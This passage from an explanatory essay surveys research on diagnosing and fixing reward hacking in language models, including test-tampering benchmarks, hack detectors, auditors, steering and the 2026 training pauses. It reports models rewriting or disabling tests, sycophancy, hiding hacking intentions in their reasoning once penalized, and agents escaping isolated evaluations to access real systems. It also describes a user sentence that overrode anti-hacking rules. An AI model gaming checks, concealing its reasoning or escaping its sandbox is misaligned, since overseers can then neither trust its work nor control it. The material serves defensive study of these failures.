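Plotting quality against the amount of optimization doesn't identify the mechanism either. The curve can take any of the four shapes Khalaf and colleagues described, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that an imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee any particular one.

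### Testing for causal failure

To test for causal failure, the company checks whether the problem disappears when it selects for a high pass rate instead of training for one. It generates several solutions per task with the old version and selects among them so that the average pass rate is 80%, the same as the new version's. Users accept 60% of the selected solutions and 40% of the new version's. Selection raised both M and G, while training raised M but lowered G, which suggests a causal failure.

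The drugs in CAST failed in the same way: naturally having few extra heartbeats was a good sign, but suppressing them was harmful.

For language models, however, the line between selecting and intervening is blurred. In theory, training with a KL penalty only changes the probabilities of answers that the reference policy could already give. Suppose the old version writes code that games the tests once in 10,000 solutions. If the company generates 20 solutions for a task, the chance of getting at least one hack is 0.2%. If it generates 20,000, the chance is 86%, and the hack will probably be among the top scorers. The failure then also appears under selection and looks extremal, so the company could reach a different diagnosis of the same hack just by generating more solutions.

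*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a failure that persists under selection. Three possible outputs have acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward weights acceptability at 60% and a spurious score at 40%. The third output is rare and the least acceptable, but it gets the highest reward. Reward and acceptability are positively correlated under the reference policy, yet strong enough optimization picks the third output every time.

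A clear result shows only that training changed something besides quality, and it may take another test to find out what. In *Better Call Reward*, the model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Or, because the proxy rewarded long responses, it may have reached its length limit before getting to the answer, which came last. The roughly 35 answers it gave were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, which is weak evidence that it hadn't lost the ability to answer. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers have not yet done this.

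### Testing for adversarial failure

If an agent is gaming a metric, its behaviour should change when people announce the metric and change back when they hide it. The company can check this by choosing tasks at random, removing their tests from the agent's workspace and not mentioning the tests. For example, the new version's pass rate might fall to 70% and acceptance rise to 46%, then both return to their previous levels when the tests are visible again.

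At a pass rate of 70%, users would have accepted about 55% of the old version's solutions. Hiding the tests therefore reduces the shortfall from 20 points to 9, so about half of the problem depends on the agent seeing the tests. The rest seems to be a habit from training that persists when the tests are hidden. I would call this failure partly adversarial and partly causal.

The company needs to measure G as well as M, because announcing a metric can also encourage honest effort, as when pupils study for an exam. Hiding the tests might lower quality, because tests help an honest programmer understand what the user wants. If hiding them changes nothing, the agent may have guessed that hidden tests exist.

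Researchers can take away the means of gaming the metric instead of hiding it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told AI models to open files one at a time, without using scripts or delegating to other agents. In 60 sessions with six models, none complied, although Claude Sonnet 4, for example, agreed to the instruction all ten times. When Shin removed the tools for delegating work, compliance rose to about 75%. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since the models could no longer delegate. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of 15 sessions in which the model had complied, so this kind of test needs a log of what the model did.

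Small distortions are hard to detect. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an agent that reports its chance of success and gains both from being accurate and from getting permission to act. An agent that exaggerates looks like an honest agent with better prospects. The number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting one a tenth as large takes 100 times as many outcomes.

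Clustering in reports from many agents can be another clue. In Lovén and Tarkoma's main example, the person in charge wants to approve agents with at least a 40% chance of success, but sets the threshold at 70% to allow for exaggeration. Agents whose true chances are between 40% and 70% then all report exactly 70%. Honest reports wouldn't cluster like this. The false pollution readings in Gujarat similarly clustered just below the legal limit.

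### What automated detectors can tell

Automated detectors need fewer resources than these tests, but they detect reward hacking without identifying its cause. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small neural network on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents working on command-line tasks. Some of the agents had completed the task honestly, and others had exploited flaws in the program that checks the result. The detector caught 83% of the hacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the other runs.

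Belenky and colleagues also compared their detector with GPT-5.4, which read the records and rated how suspicious they were. On the same 442 runs and at the same false alarm rate, the detector caught 91% of hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. They roughly estimate that the detector costs one ten-thousandth as much per run as GPT-5.4.

The detector relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Without that text, the detector caught only 9% of hacks, and a version trained without the text caught 23%. When another model reworded the reasoning in 30 hacks that the detector had caught, the detector missed seven of them. The researchers who built the collection had prompted the agents to hack, so agents that start hacking on their own might leave different traces.

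Almost a third of the test runs were hacks. If only 1% of a company's runs were hacks, 10,000 runs would contain 100 of them. The detector would catch about 83 and raise about 495 false alarms, so six out of seven flags would be wrong.

Correctly flagging a run as a hack still doesn't show what caused it. The agent may have read the checking program to find the expected output, or written an empty function that happened to pass. Belenky and colleagues originally hoped to discover types of hack by grouping similar runs and asking a language model to name the groups, but the groups were almost unrelated to whether a run was a hack. They now suggest labelling each run with one of the four Goodhart types, which they leave to future work.

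*Better Call Reward* used a simpler detector, the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training. It should be close to 1 when the proxy is working, and it ended at -0.02. By then the proxy no longer tracked true reward, but several mechanisms could have caused this. Another of the paper's scores, meant to measure how lawyerly an answer looked, depended almost entirely on length. It was already 0.84 out of 1 before training and reached 0.98 afterwards, so it had little room left to rise.

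### How consistently people use the labels

Labelling thousands of runs would help only if people agreed on what the labels mean, and recent work suggests that they don't. The meaning of "regressional" varies most. Belenky and colleagues and Shin both cite Manheim and Garrabrant for the term but use it differently. Mateusz interprets it a third way in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. The last column is my own reading.

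| Work | What it calls regressional | Closest type in Garrabrant's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Belenky and colleagues | A correlation that weakens under optimization pressure | Extremal |
| Shin | A reward that depends on what a model writes but not on what it does | Causal |
| Mateusz | An action that affects the measure directly as well as through the goal | Causal |

Garrabrant's advice on regressional failure is to keep choosing the highest score. A developer who applied that advice to Belenky and colleagues' version of regressional failure could do real damage. Their example is an agent that optimizes for fast code until the code is impossible to maintain.

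Belenky and colleagues also put very similar behaviour into two categories, classifying tests that cover every line of code without checking the logic as extremal and tests that pass without the careful work that usually accompanies good tests as causal. They count a model trained to be agreeable as adversarial, with the training signal as the adversary, although Garrabrant's definition requires a second agent with its own goal. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the four types as a way to separate harmless drift from optimization that targets the gap between proxy and goal, which reduces them to two.

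People who try to follow Garrabrant closely have trouble too. In a 2018 forum exercise, a writer applied the four types to agreement, a common proxy in arguments. People tend to agree more with the powerful, and the writer tried to decide which type of failure this was. The writer chose adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and invited readers to argue for extremal. The writer also thought that regressional and extremal cases could be the same error at different sizes, with extremal meaning outside the normal range of experience.

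A reader suggested that a regressional proxy fails as soon as anyone optimizes it, whereas an extremal one works until it reaches very high values. The reader's example of a regressional failure was automatically deleting all incoming email to keep an empty inbox. Garrabrant would probably call that failure causal, since it changes the proxy without getting any work done.

Failures are hard to classify partly because the scheme mixes two kinds of definition. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* notes that the taxonomy defines the regressional and extremal types statistically but the adversarial type in terms of agents. A single failure can therefore fit both kinds of definition. The paper also considers "adversarial" too broad to be very useful. Developers can avoid some of this confusion by reporting the test result along with the label, for example that hiding the tests removed half of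 the shortfall.

### Other ways to classify failures

Mateusz, who credits the ideas to a colleague named Justin, classifies failures by what the designer got wrong about how an action affects the goal:

- **Structure:** which things cause which. Drug developers targeted the plaques found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom.
- **Function:** how much one thing changes another, and in which direction. Doctors advised parents to keep small children away from allergens, which turned out to make allergies more likely.
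- **Randomness:** how chance varies. Planners who assume that very severe accidents are rarer than they are will prepare too little for them.

Each error can arise because the designer was wrong from the start (a learning failure), because the world has since changed (a transfer failure), or because the designer's own action changed it (a non-interference failure). Under this scheme, causal Goodhart is an error of structure and extremal Goodhart is an error of function. In adversarial Goodhart, the world has changed since the designer learned about it.

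The three reasons are easier to test for than the four mechanisms. The coding company can look at the old version's solutions to check whether the pass rate was ever a good guide, and the table shows that it was. It can run the old version on this month's tasks to check whether the world has changed. If users still accept 50% of its solutions, the company's own training broke the link. This diagnosis doesn't depend on whether anyone considers the model an agent. But Mateusz assumes for simplicity that designers learn first and act later, so the scheme doesn't yet cover developers who keep updating a reward model during training.

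*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classifies hacks by what the model exploits. This can be a surface feature of its answers, the evaluator's inability to tell certain answers apart, the way the evaluator and the model adapt to each other, or the system around them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* distinguishes the Goodhart regime, in which the model exploits a fixed evaluation, from the Campbell regime, in which it makes outputs harder to evaluate. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors of equal difficulty in each successive version's outputs, that would suggest the Campbell regime.

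## Fixing the diagnosed cause

Once developers know which exploit is raising the score, they can try to remove the reward for that exploit instead of limiting optimization as a whole. Shrinkage does this for noise, and a randomized trial can show whether raising the proxy raises the goal at all. For language models, most experiments with tailored fixes target padded answers or test tampering, and only some also try a generic limit.

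### Early fixes for length bias

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the most common form of reward hacking is exploiting writing style, especially length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They sorted answers by length into bands of 20 tokens (word fragments) and compared rewards within each band before and after reinforcement learning. In this comparison, only 2% of the gain in reward remained for long-form questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

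They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On long-form questions, the resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, almost as many as the 58% it won with the real reward model. Without the KL penalty, the model trained on the length formula won only 53%, perhaps because the penalty had discouraged repetitive filler and so led the model to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

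Singhal and colleagues tried two generic limits, tripling the KL penalty and rescaling the rewards. They also tried two fixes for length, skipping training updates from very long answers and subtracting points for length. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer, then the share of comparisons won against standard training. "Failed" means that the reward didn't rise during training.

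| Method | Long-form questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard training | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Skipping long answers | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |

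On long-form questions, three of the methods produced answers of almost the same length. The tailored method won 48% of comparisons and the generic ones won 45% and 49%, but with 500 test questions, chance could easily produce differences of that size. The tailored fixes also failed in four of their six trials. In conversations, however, the length penalty shortened the answers considerably, while the stronger KL penalty didn't shorten them at all. Language models judged the answers and may themselves have favoured long ones.

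Correcting the training data made the reward model less accurate. When the preference data for long-form questions was balanced so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.72 to -0.13. But accuracy also dropped, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing, because the model had been learning little besides length.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. The model has two outputs that together predict which answer people prefer. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length output and use the other for reinforcement learning. The reward's correlation with length fell to about zero, while its accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

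To compare this with other methods, the researchers trained models with many different settings and plotted GPT-4's verdicts against average answer length, so that methods were compared on answers of the same length. A stronger KL penalty kept answers from getting too long, but it also kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered its scores. Limiting the size of each update more tightly gained about 2.5 points. Capping the reward helped only at well-chosen levels, and a length penalty helped less than the separate length output. The separate output gave the best results at every length from 210 tokens up, even though the alternatives had more tuning.

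Eight students also preferred its answers at each of three lengths, but they were comparing them with answers from a length penalty, which is another tailored fix. The method didn't remove all of the length bias. When people had preferred the shorter of two answers, the reward model scored that answer higher 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% but still below chance.

### Later work on length

Both studies used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since applied similar fixes to models that reason at length. *CoLD* (2025) deals with reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. It combines a fixed length penalty with a small learned model of wordiness, because phrases that add nothing can raise the reward in ways that a token count doesn't capture.

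*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a better result on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On a test of chat quality, standard reinforcement learning doubled the model's average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a length correction built into the reward, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the quality score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers in these runs got longer at first and then shorter, so the correction apparently allowed longer answers while the extra length was useful.

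### Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could measure hacking exactly. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, such as making 13 from 2, 3 and 7 with 2 × 3 + 7. It can edit two files, one containing the problem and the other a program that checks the solution. The proxy is whether the program, after any edits, accepts the solution. The true reward is whether the solution is correct for the original problem, and the model never receives this reward during training.

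Only two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then gave the other models some preliminary training on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the check. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed because o4-mini had tampered with the files without being asked to. After this training, several of the models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking more than 96% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B still almost never hacked.

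The researchers tested several fixes on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Fix | Hacking | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mild warning against tampering | Below 20% | Settled near 40% |
| Strict warning against tampering | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for each hack | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing the hacked solutions before training | Near zero | About 78% |

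Only the penalties and the cleaned data controlled hacking while preserving the model's ability to solve the problems. A developer who measured only the hacking rate would also have considered the strict warning a success.

All these fixes target an exploit the researchers already knew about. The experiment included no generic limits, such as a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stopping point, so its results can be used to rank the tailored fixes but not to show that they work better than generic limits.

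The penalty subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 that a hack would otherwise earn. Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly 20% of the time and can always hack it. Honest attempts earn 0.2 on average. A hack earns 0.75 with the smallest penalty and 0.25 with the largest, so hacking still earns more reward on that problem. In the experiment, however, even the smallest penalty kept hacking below 20%, and larger penalties suppressed it more.

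The two most successful fixes also relied on unusually good information. Cleaning the data requires knowing which solutions are correct, though only once and for a fixed set. The penalty requires a detector during training. Detection is easy here because every hack changes a part of the files that should stay the same, so a simple file comparison reveals it. Detecting flattery or a subtly misleading argument would be much harder.

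The penalty also helped outside the number puzzles. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% with no penalty to 15% with the largest one. On a harder set, it fell from 14% to 3%.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues proposed in 2025, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that tells the model to use the exploit, then remove the instruction after training. This is meant to teach the model to hack when told to, rather than in general. When Khalifa and colleagues tried it on two models, both hacked nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it.

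Researchers at Anthropic used the method in 2025 to address a different problem. Claude models that learned to hack coding tests had also begun to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, even though the model still hacked in training. Inoculation can therefore change what a model learns from hacking without making the reward harder to hack.

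This makes inoculation useful when developers know that an exploit exists but can't detect each use of it, which a penalty would require. However, a model that has used an exploit thousands of times in training can still use it afterwards, and a user's request that resembles the training instruction might bring the behaviour back.

### Penalizing signs of a shortcut

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small language models rewrite the tests for their own code. In the first ten or so training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but still failed them. For about the next 15 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time in a different way that always worked.

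The researchers suspected that the models went back to hacking because honest work earned so little reward. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and went back to hacking. Limiting how many correct solutions could count towards each training update made both models go back to hacking sooner. One tailored fix is therefore to train the model on problems it has a reasonable chance of solving.

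Their main fix uses the model's internal activity. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, in which one speaker was taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other wasn't. They averaged the difference in the model's activity between the two sentences of each pair to get a "shortcut" direction. They then gave less reward to answers with unusually high activity in this direction. They compared this with a penalty from another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, which they asked only whether an answer seemed to exploit the tests.

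| Training | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Problems solved, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama-3.2-3B | Problems solved, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a language model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Lower reward for shortcut activity | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

All the runs used the same weak KL penalty, so the study doesn't show what a stronger one would have done. The language model's penalty is the closest to a generic remedy because its instructions didn't mention rewriting tests. It achieved most of the reduction in hacking, but the shortcut penalty did better on both measures.

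Taking away access to the tests during training worked best. The researchers restored access afterwards to measure how often these models would hack. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler than their method, and they gave the models access mainly to study how hacking develops. When developers know which permission makes an exploit possible, removing it is an obvious first step. Reading the model's internal activity makes more sense for exploits that nobody can block so directly.

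### Taking the reward apart

Developers may know that a model is hacking its reward but not which part it is exploiting. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to work this out from the model's behaviour. They collect answers from the model before and after RLHF and train a new reward model to tell which answer came from the later version. A second network then divides each reward into contributions from many features, such as repeating the question or adding caveats.

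To find the suspicious features, they need about 100 to 500 answers already known to be hacked. They compare each feature's average contribution on these answers with its usual contribution, using a threshold of two standard deviations to flag it. Suppose repetition usually adds 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.5 on hacked answers. That is three standard deviations above normal, so they flag it. If clear explanations usually add 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and add 1.2 on hacked answers, the difference is less than one standard deviation. They don't flag this feature, even though it contributes more to the hacked answers than repetition does.

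They then retrain the model in one of four ways: ignoring the flagged features, penalizing them, capping their total contribution, or having the model imitate its own best answers that don't rely on them. The table compares penalizing the features with other methods. From left to right, its columns give the true reward in an artificial test with a gold reward model, the win rate against answers of the same length, and the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

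| Method | True reward | Wins at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.52 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 54.8% | 18.2% |
| Capped rewards | 3.72 | 53.8% | 19.5% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| Penalizing the flagged features | 4.38 | 67.2% | 8.2% |

The tailored method did better on every measure, and the model became slightly more likely to refuse harmful requests. But the table gives only one setting for each generic limit, and developers who tuned the KL penalty for each task might get better results from it. The tailored method also had labelled examples of the hacks, which the KL penalty doesn't use.

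### Training an auditor against a hacker

A related method by an overlapping team finds exploits automatically by training two systems against each other (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*). The hacker is a language model trained to get high rewards without being detected. The auditor uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine.

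After this contest, they use the auditor to train the model they actually want. They multiply each reward by the auditor's probability that the answer is genuine, raised to a power that sets how strict the method is. In their tests, the auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21, although the reward model scored the two groups almost equally. With a power of 2, a typical genuine answer keeps 79% of its reward and a typical exploit keeps 4%, so genuine answers can earn more even if the auditor is sometimes wrong.

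The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming code tests | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No fix | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
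| Separate length output | 48.4% | 67.2 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor reduced both exploits the most, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers helped less, probably because the retrained model then stays fixed and the language model can find ways around it. The auditor is also fixed at that stage, but it has already faced an opponent trying to fool it.

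The separate length output from Chen and colleagues is meant to correct length, but it reduced sycophancy and code gaming more than the KL penalty did. The exploits may share some features, or the KL penalty may have been too weak for a fair comparison.

### Comparisons at an equal rate of hacking

None of these studies compares a tailored fix with a generic limit at an equal rate of hacking. Developers can nearly always reduce hacking further by making a generic limit stricter, so results at a single KL setting can't show whether the tailored fix is better or merely stricter. Chen and colleagues come closest by comparing methods at equal answer length, but length is only one sign of hacking.

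The auditor experiment allows a rough estimate of how helpful the model would be if a stronger KL penalty reduced sycophancy to 36.4%, as the auditor did. An extremely strong penalty would keep the model as it was before reinforcement learning, with 34.1% sycophancy and a helpfulness score of 44.8. The tested penalty gave 53.8% and 70.1. Linear interpolation between these points gives a helpfulness score of about 48 at 36.4% sycophancy. The true score could be higher, because the first reductions in sycophancy seem to lower helpfulness less than later ones. But even if further reductions lowered helpfulness at the same rate as the first, the score would be only about 59, compared with 78.6 for the auditor.

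This suggests that the auditor's advantage over a KL penalty is real in that experiment. The estimate can't show whether the auditor also has an advantage over other generic limits, such as the chi-squared penalty, which none of these studies included.

### Secret and random measures for people

When people are gaming a measure, an institution can make it harder for them to know what to game by keeping the measure secret, choosing it at random, or deciding afterwards what to count.

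In a variant of the earlier example, the teacher divides 10 hours a week between reading and arithmetic, and test scores, like learning, grow with the square root of the hours spent on each subject. If the bonus depends on reading scores alone, the teacher will spend all 10 hours on reading. If the school instead tosses a coin at the end of the year to decide which subject counts, the teacher maximizes the expected bonus by splitting the hours evenly, which is also best for learning.

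The choice can be somewhat predictable. If the teacher thinks reading has a 60% chance of being chosen, reading gets 69% of the hours, and total learning is only 2% below its maximum. If the chance is 90%, reading gets 99% of the hours and the loss is 22%. Secret measures work similarly, so they become less useful as people work out what is being rewarded. Choosing the measure afterwards has the same effect as keeping it secret if people can't predict the choice.

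The example depends on diminishing returns. If test scores rose by the same amount for every hour, a teacher who thought reading even slightly more likely to be tested would spend all 10 hours on it. The possible measures must also together cover the whole goal, since a coin toss gives the teacher no reason to spend time on a subject that the school never tests.

A field experiment in Chile directly tested unpredictable inspections. Chile bans sales of hake, an overfished species, for a month each year, but many market vendors sell it anyway. The economists Andrés González-Lira and Mushfiq Mobarak arranged for inspectors to visit some markets on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one, then sent undercover shoppers to check whether vendors were still selling hake. Unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales much more. Visiting more often backfired, because the vendors learned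 how the inspections worked and got better at evading them. An information campaign that discouraged customers from buying hake worked about as well as the unpredictable visits and was easier to carry out.

A developer who only increased monitoring could make the same mistake as the inspectors who visited more often. But making the measurements unpredictable wouldn't have helped in CAST, because predicting them didn't change the drugs' effect on survival.

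### When a tailored fix misses

A fix for one exploit can leave another one open. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B hacked almost entirely by disabling the check, while a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, always changed the problem to one it could solve. Developers who had studied only the larger model might have locked only the checking program, which would have stopped none of the smaller model's hacks. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this by penalizing both kinds of hack, but they knew about both in advance.

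The two models were also trained differently. The larger one learned from o4-mini's solutions and may have picked up its exploit from them, while the smaller one found its own during reinforcement learning. A fix based on the hacks in one training run may therefore not suit the next.

A penalty can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues of a model that could change its tests. At first, the model's written reasoning revealed its hacks. Under further pressure, it learned to conceal its intentions there but kept hacking at a high rate. A developer who relied on a detector that read the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, their model became overconfident, and a developer who measured only length would have missed that too.

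Some fixes fail because the diagnosis is wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics and then removed the length signal from each. Before the removal, only one of the five was more accurate when the correct answer was long. The other four were more accurate when it was short, so they seem to have been biased toward short answers, the opposite of the bias developers usually worry about. A length penalty would probably have made those four worse.

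Removing the length signal, unlike penalizing length, doesn't require guessing the direction of the bias. It significantly raised accuracy on long correct answers for three of the four reward models, in one case from 56.2% to 75.5%. But for the fourth, which had favoured long answers, that accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. Its accuracy on short correct answers was also below 50% after the removal, which suggests that it had relied mainly on length. Developers would have needed to replace that model rather than repair it.

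Developers can also mistake an honest error for a hack. A program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may hard-code the visible answers or just contain a bug. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to tell these cases apart and compared its judgments with people's. Agreement was moderate to substantial, at 0.60 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A penalty based on such judgments would sometimes punish a model for an honest attempt, which could make hacking more rewarding relative to honest work.

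Even an accurate fix may not transfer to another task. Beigi and colleagues trained their auditor on one exploit and tested it on others. An auditor trained on sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens, close to the 162 achieved by one trained on length. But it reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, compared with 19.6% for an auditor trained on code. The researchers also found that training the hacker model to game code raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, even though nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy. A developer who finds one exploit therefore has reason to look for others, including in tasks where nobody has yet seen a problem.

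## What each kind of remedy costs, and how to choose

A remedy can stop an exploit and still not be worth using if it also makes the model do less useful work. This loss of useful performance is the remedy's capability cost. To compare two remedies fairly, developers have to measure the loss at the same failure rate, for example by adjusting each remedy until the model cheats on 5% of tasks.

Developers can compare remedies fairly by running each at several strengths and comparing performance at the same rate of cheating. Suppose a coding model cheats on 5% of tasks and solves 60% under a strong KL penalty, but cheats on 15% and solves 70% under a tailored fix. If the developer weakened the KL penalty until the model cheated on 15% of tasks, it might solve 74%, and the KL penalty would then reduce performance less than the tailored fix does.

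Estimates of how much capability a remedy removes also have to exclude performance that didn't reflect real ability. If a model passes 50% of its tests legitimately and another 30% by cheating, a fix that removes only the cheating lowers the pass rate from 80% to 50% without making the model any less capable.

### Where the costs come from

Generic limits restrict good optimization along with bad. They are hardest to justify when there is little bad optimization to prevent, as in the four out of five experiments where Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule reduced reward with no benefit.

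Checking also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, though this varies a lot. On a fixed budget, a 20% overhead means the models can do about 17% less work.

A fix tailored to the cause of a failure can leave good optimization alone, but somebody has to investigate the failure, label examples and keep the fix up to date. The upkeep can itself become a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments (the tasks and scoring rules its models learn from) faster than it could check them. A person had to review each environment that automated monitors flagged, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as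 false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

Sometimes a generic limit itself needs diagnosing. Many training methods use clipping, which ignores an update once the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one passes a set cutoff. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that in models that generate images this ratio averaged less than 1. If the upper cutoff is 1.1 and ratios centre on 1, an update reaches the cutoff when its ratio is 10% above the centre, but if they centre on 0.9, it has to be 22% above. Clipping therefore let through most of the overconfident updates it was supposed to stop. Recentring the ratios kept true quality stable at a proxy score similar to the one at which it had previously collapsed. This did not require a heavy KL penalty, and training remained about as fast as with no penalty.

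### What steering costs

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested a tailored fix at many strengths, so remedies can be compared at an equal rate of hacking. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests that only a cheating program could pass. They measured capability on the same problems with the correct tests.

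Their method, steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes and needs no retraining. Like Wu and Tang, they looked for a direction in that activity that separates hacking from honest work. They computed one direction from averages over passages where the model chose to hack and passages where it refused, and trained another to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely. They then either pushed the activity away from hacking by a constant amount or capped it, which changed it only when it went too far towards hacking. They also tried adding rules against reward hacking to the prompt.

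The table shows some of the settings. Each figure comes from 30 problems attempted twice.

| Setting | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved with correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Averaged direction, mild cap | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Averaged direction, strict cap | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Averaged direction, constant push | 0% | 78% | 77% |
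| Trained direction, strict cap | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Trained direction, constant push | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Eight settings in the full results had no hacks. Their solve rates ranged from 65% to 82% and averaged about 74%, so eliminating the observed hacks lowered the solve rate by about one percentage point on average.

The best setting may only appear to have made the model more capable because of the optimizer's curse. If all eight settings had a true solve rate of 74% and every attempt were independent, the best of the eight would average about 82% by chance and the worst about 66%. Chance probably had a somewhat smaller effect here, because every setting was tested on the same 30 problems. The hack rates of zero are also approximate, since a model that hacks 4% of the time could easily complete 60 attempts without hacking.

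Written rules were the simplest remedy and didn't visibly reduce the model's capabilities. But most of the benefit disappeared when Meek and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message saying that any rule preventing the model from passing the tests didn't apply. They expect steering to withstand such instructions better, though they don't report testing it against this one.

On everyday writing tasks, steering had a clearer drawback. A constant push along a trained direction cut hacking from 42% to 12%, and a slightly stronger push cut it to 6%. But the stronger push also raised the share of broken answers from 6% to 11%, so the share of honest, complete answers hardly changed (82% with the weaker push, 83% with the stronger one).

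Producing the labels took a lot of compute. The study started from 103 long transcripts, each of which took about three hours to generate on a high-end chip, and only 42 contained a successful hack. The study covers one model and relies on another model's judgements. It shows that a tailored fix can sacrifice little capability, but not that a generic training limit would have sacrificed more, because it didn't test one.

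### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. Both companies responded by stopping some of their work before they had fully diagnosed the problem.

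OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

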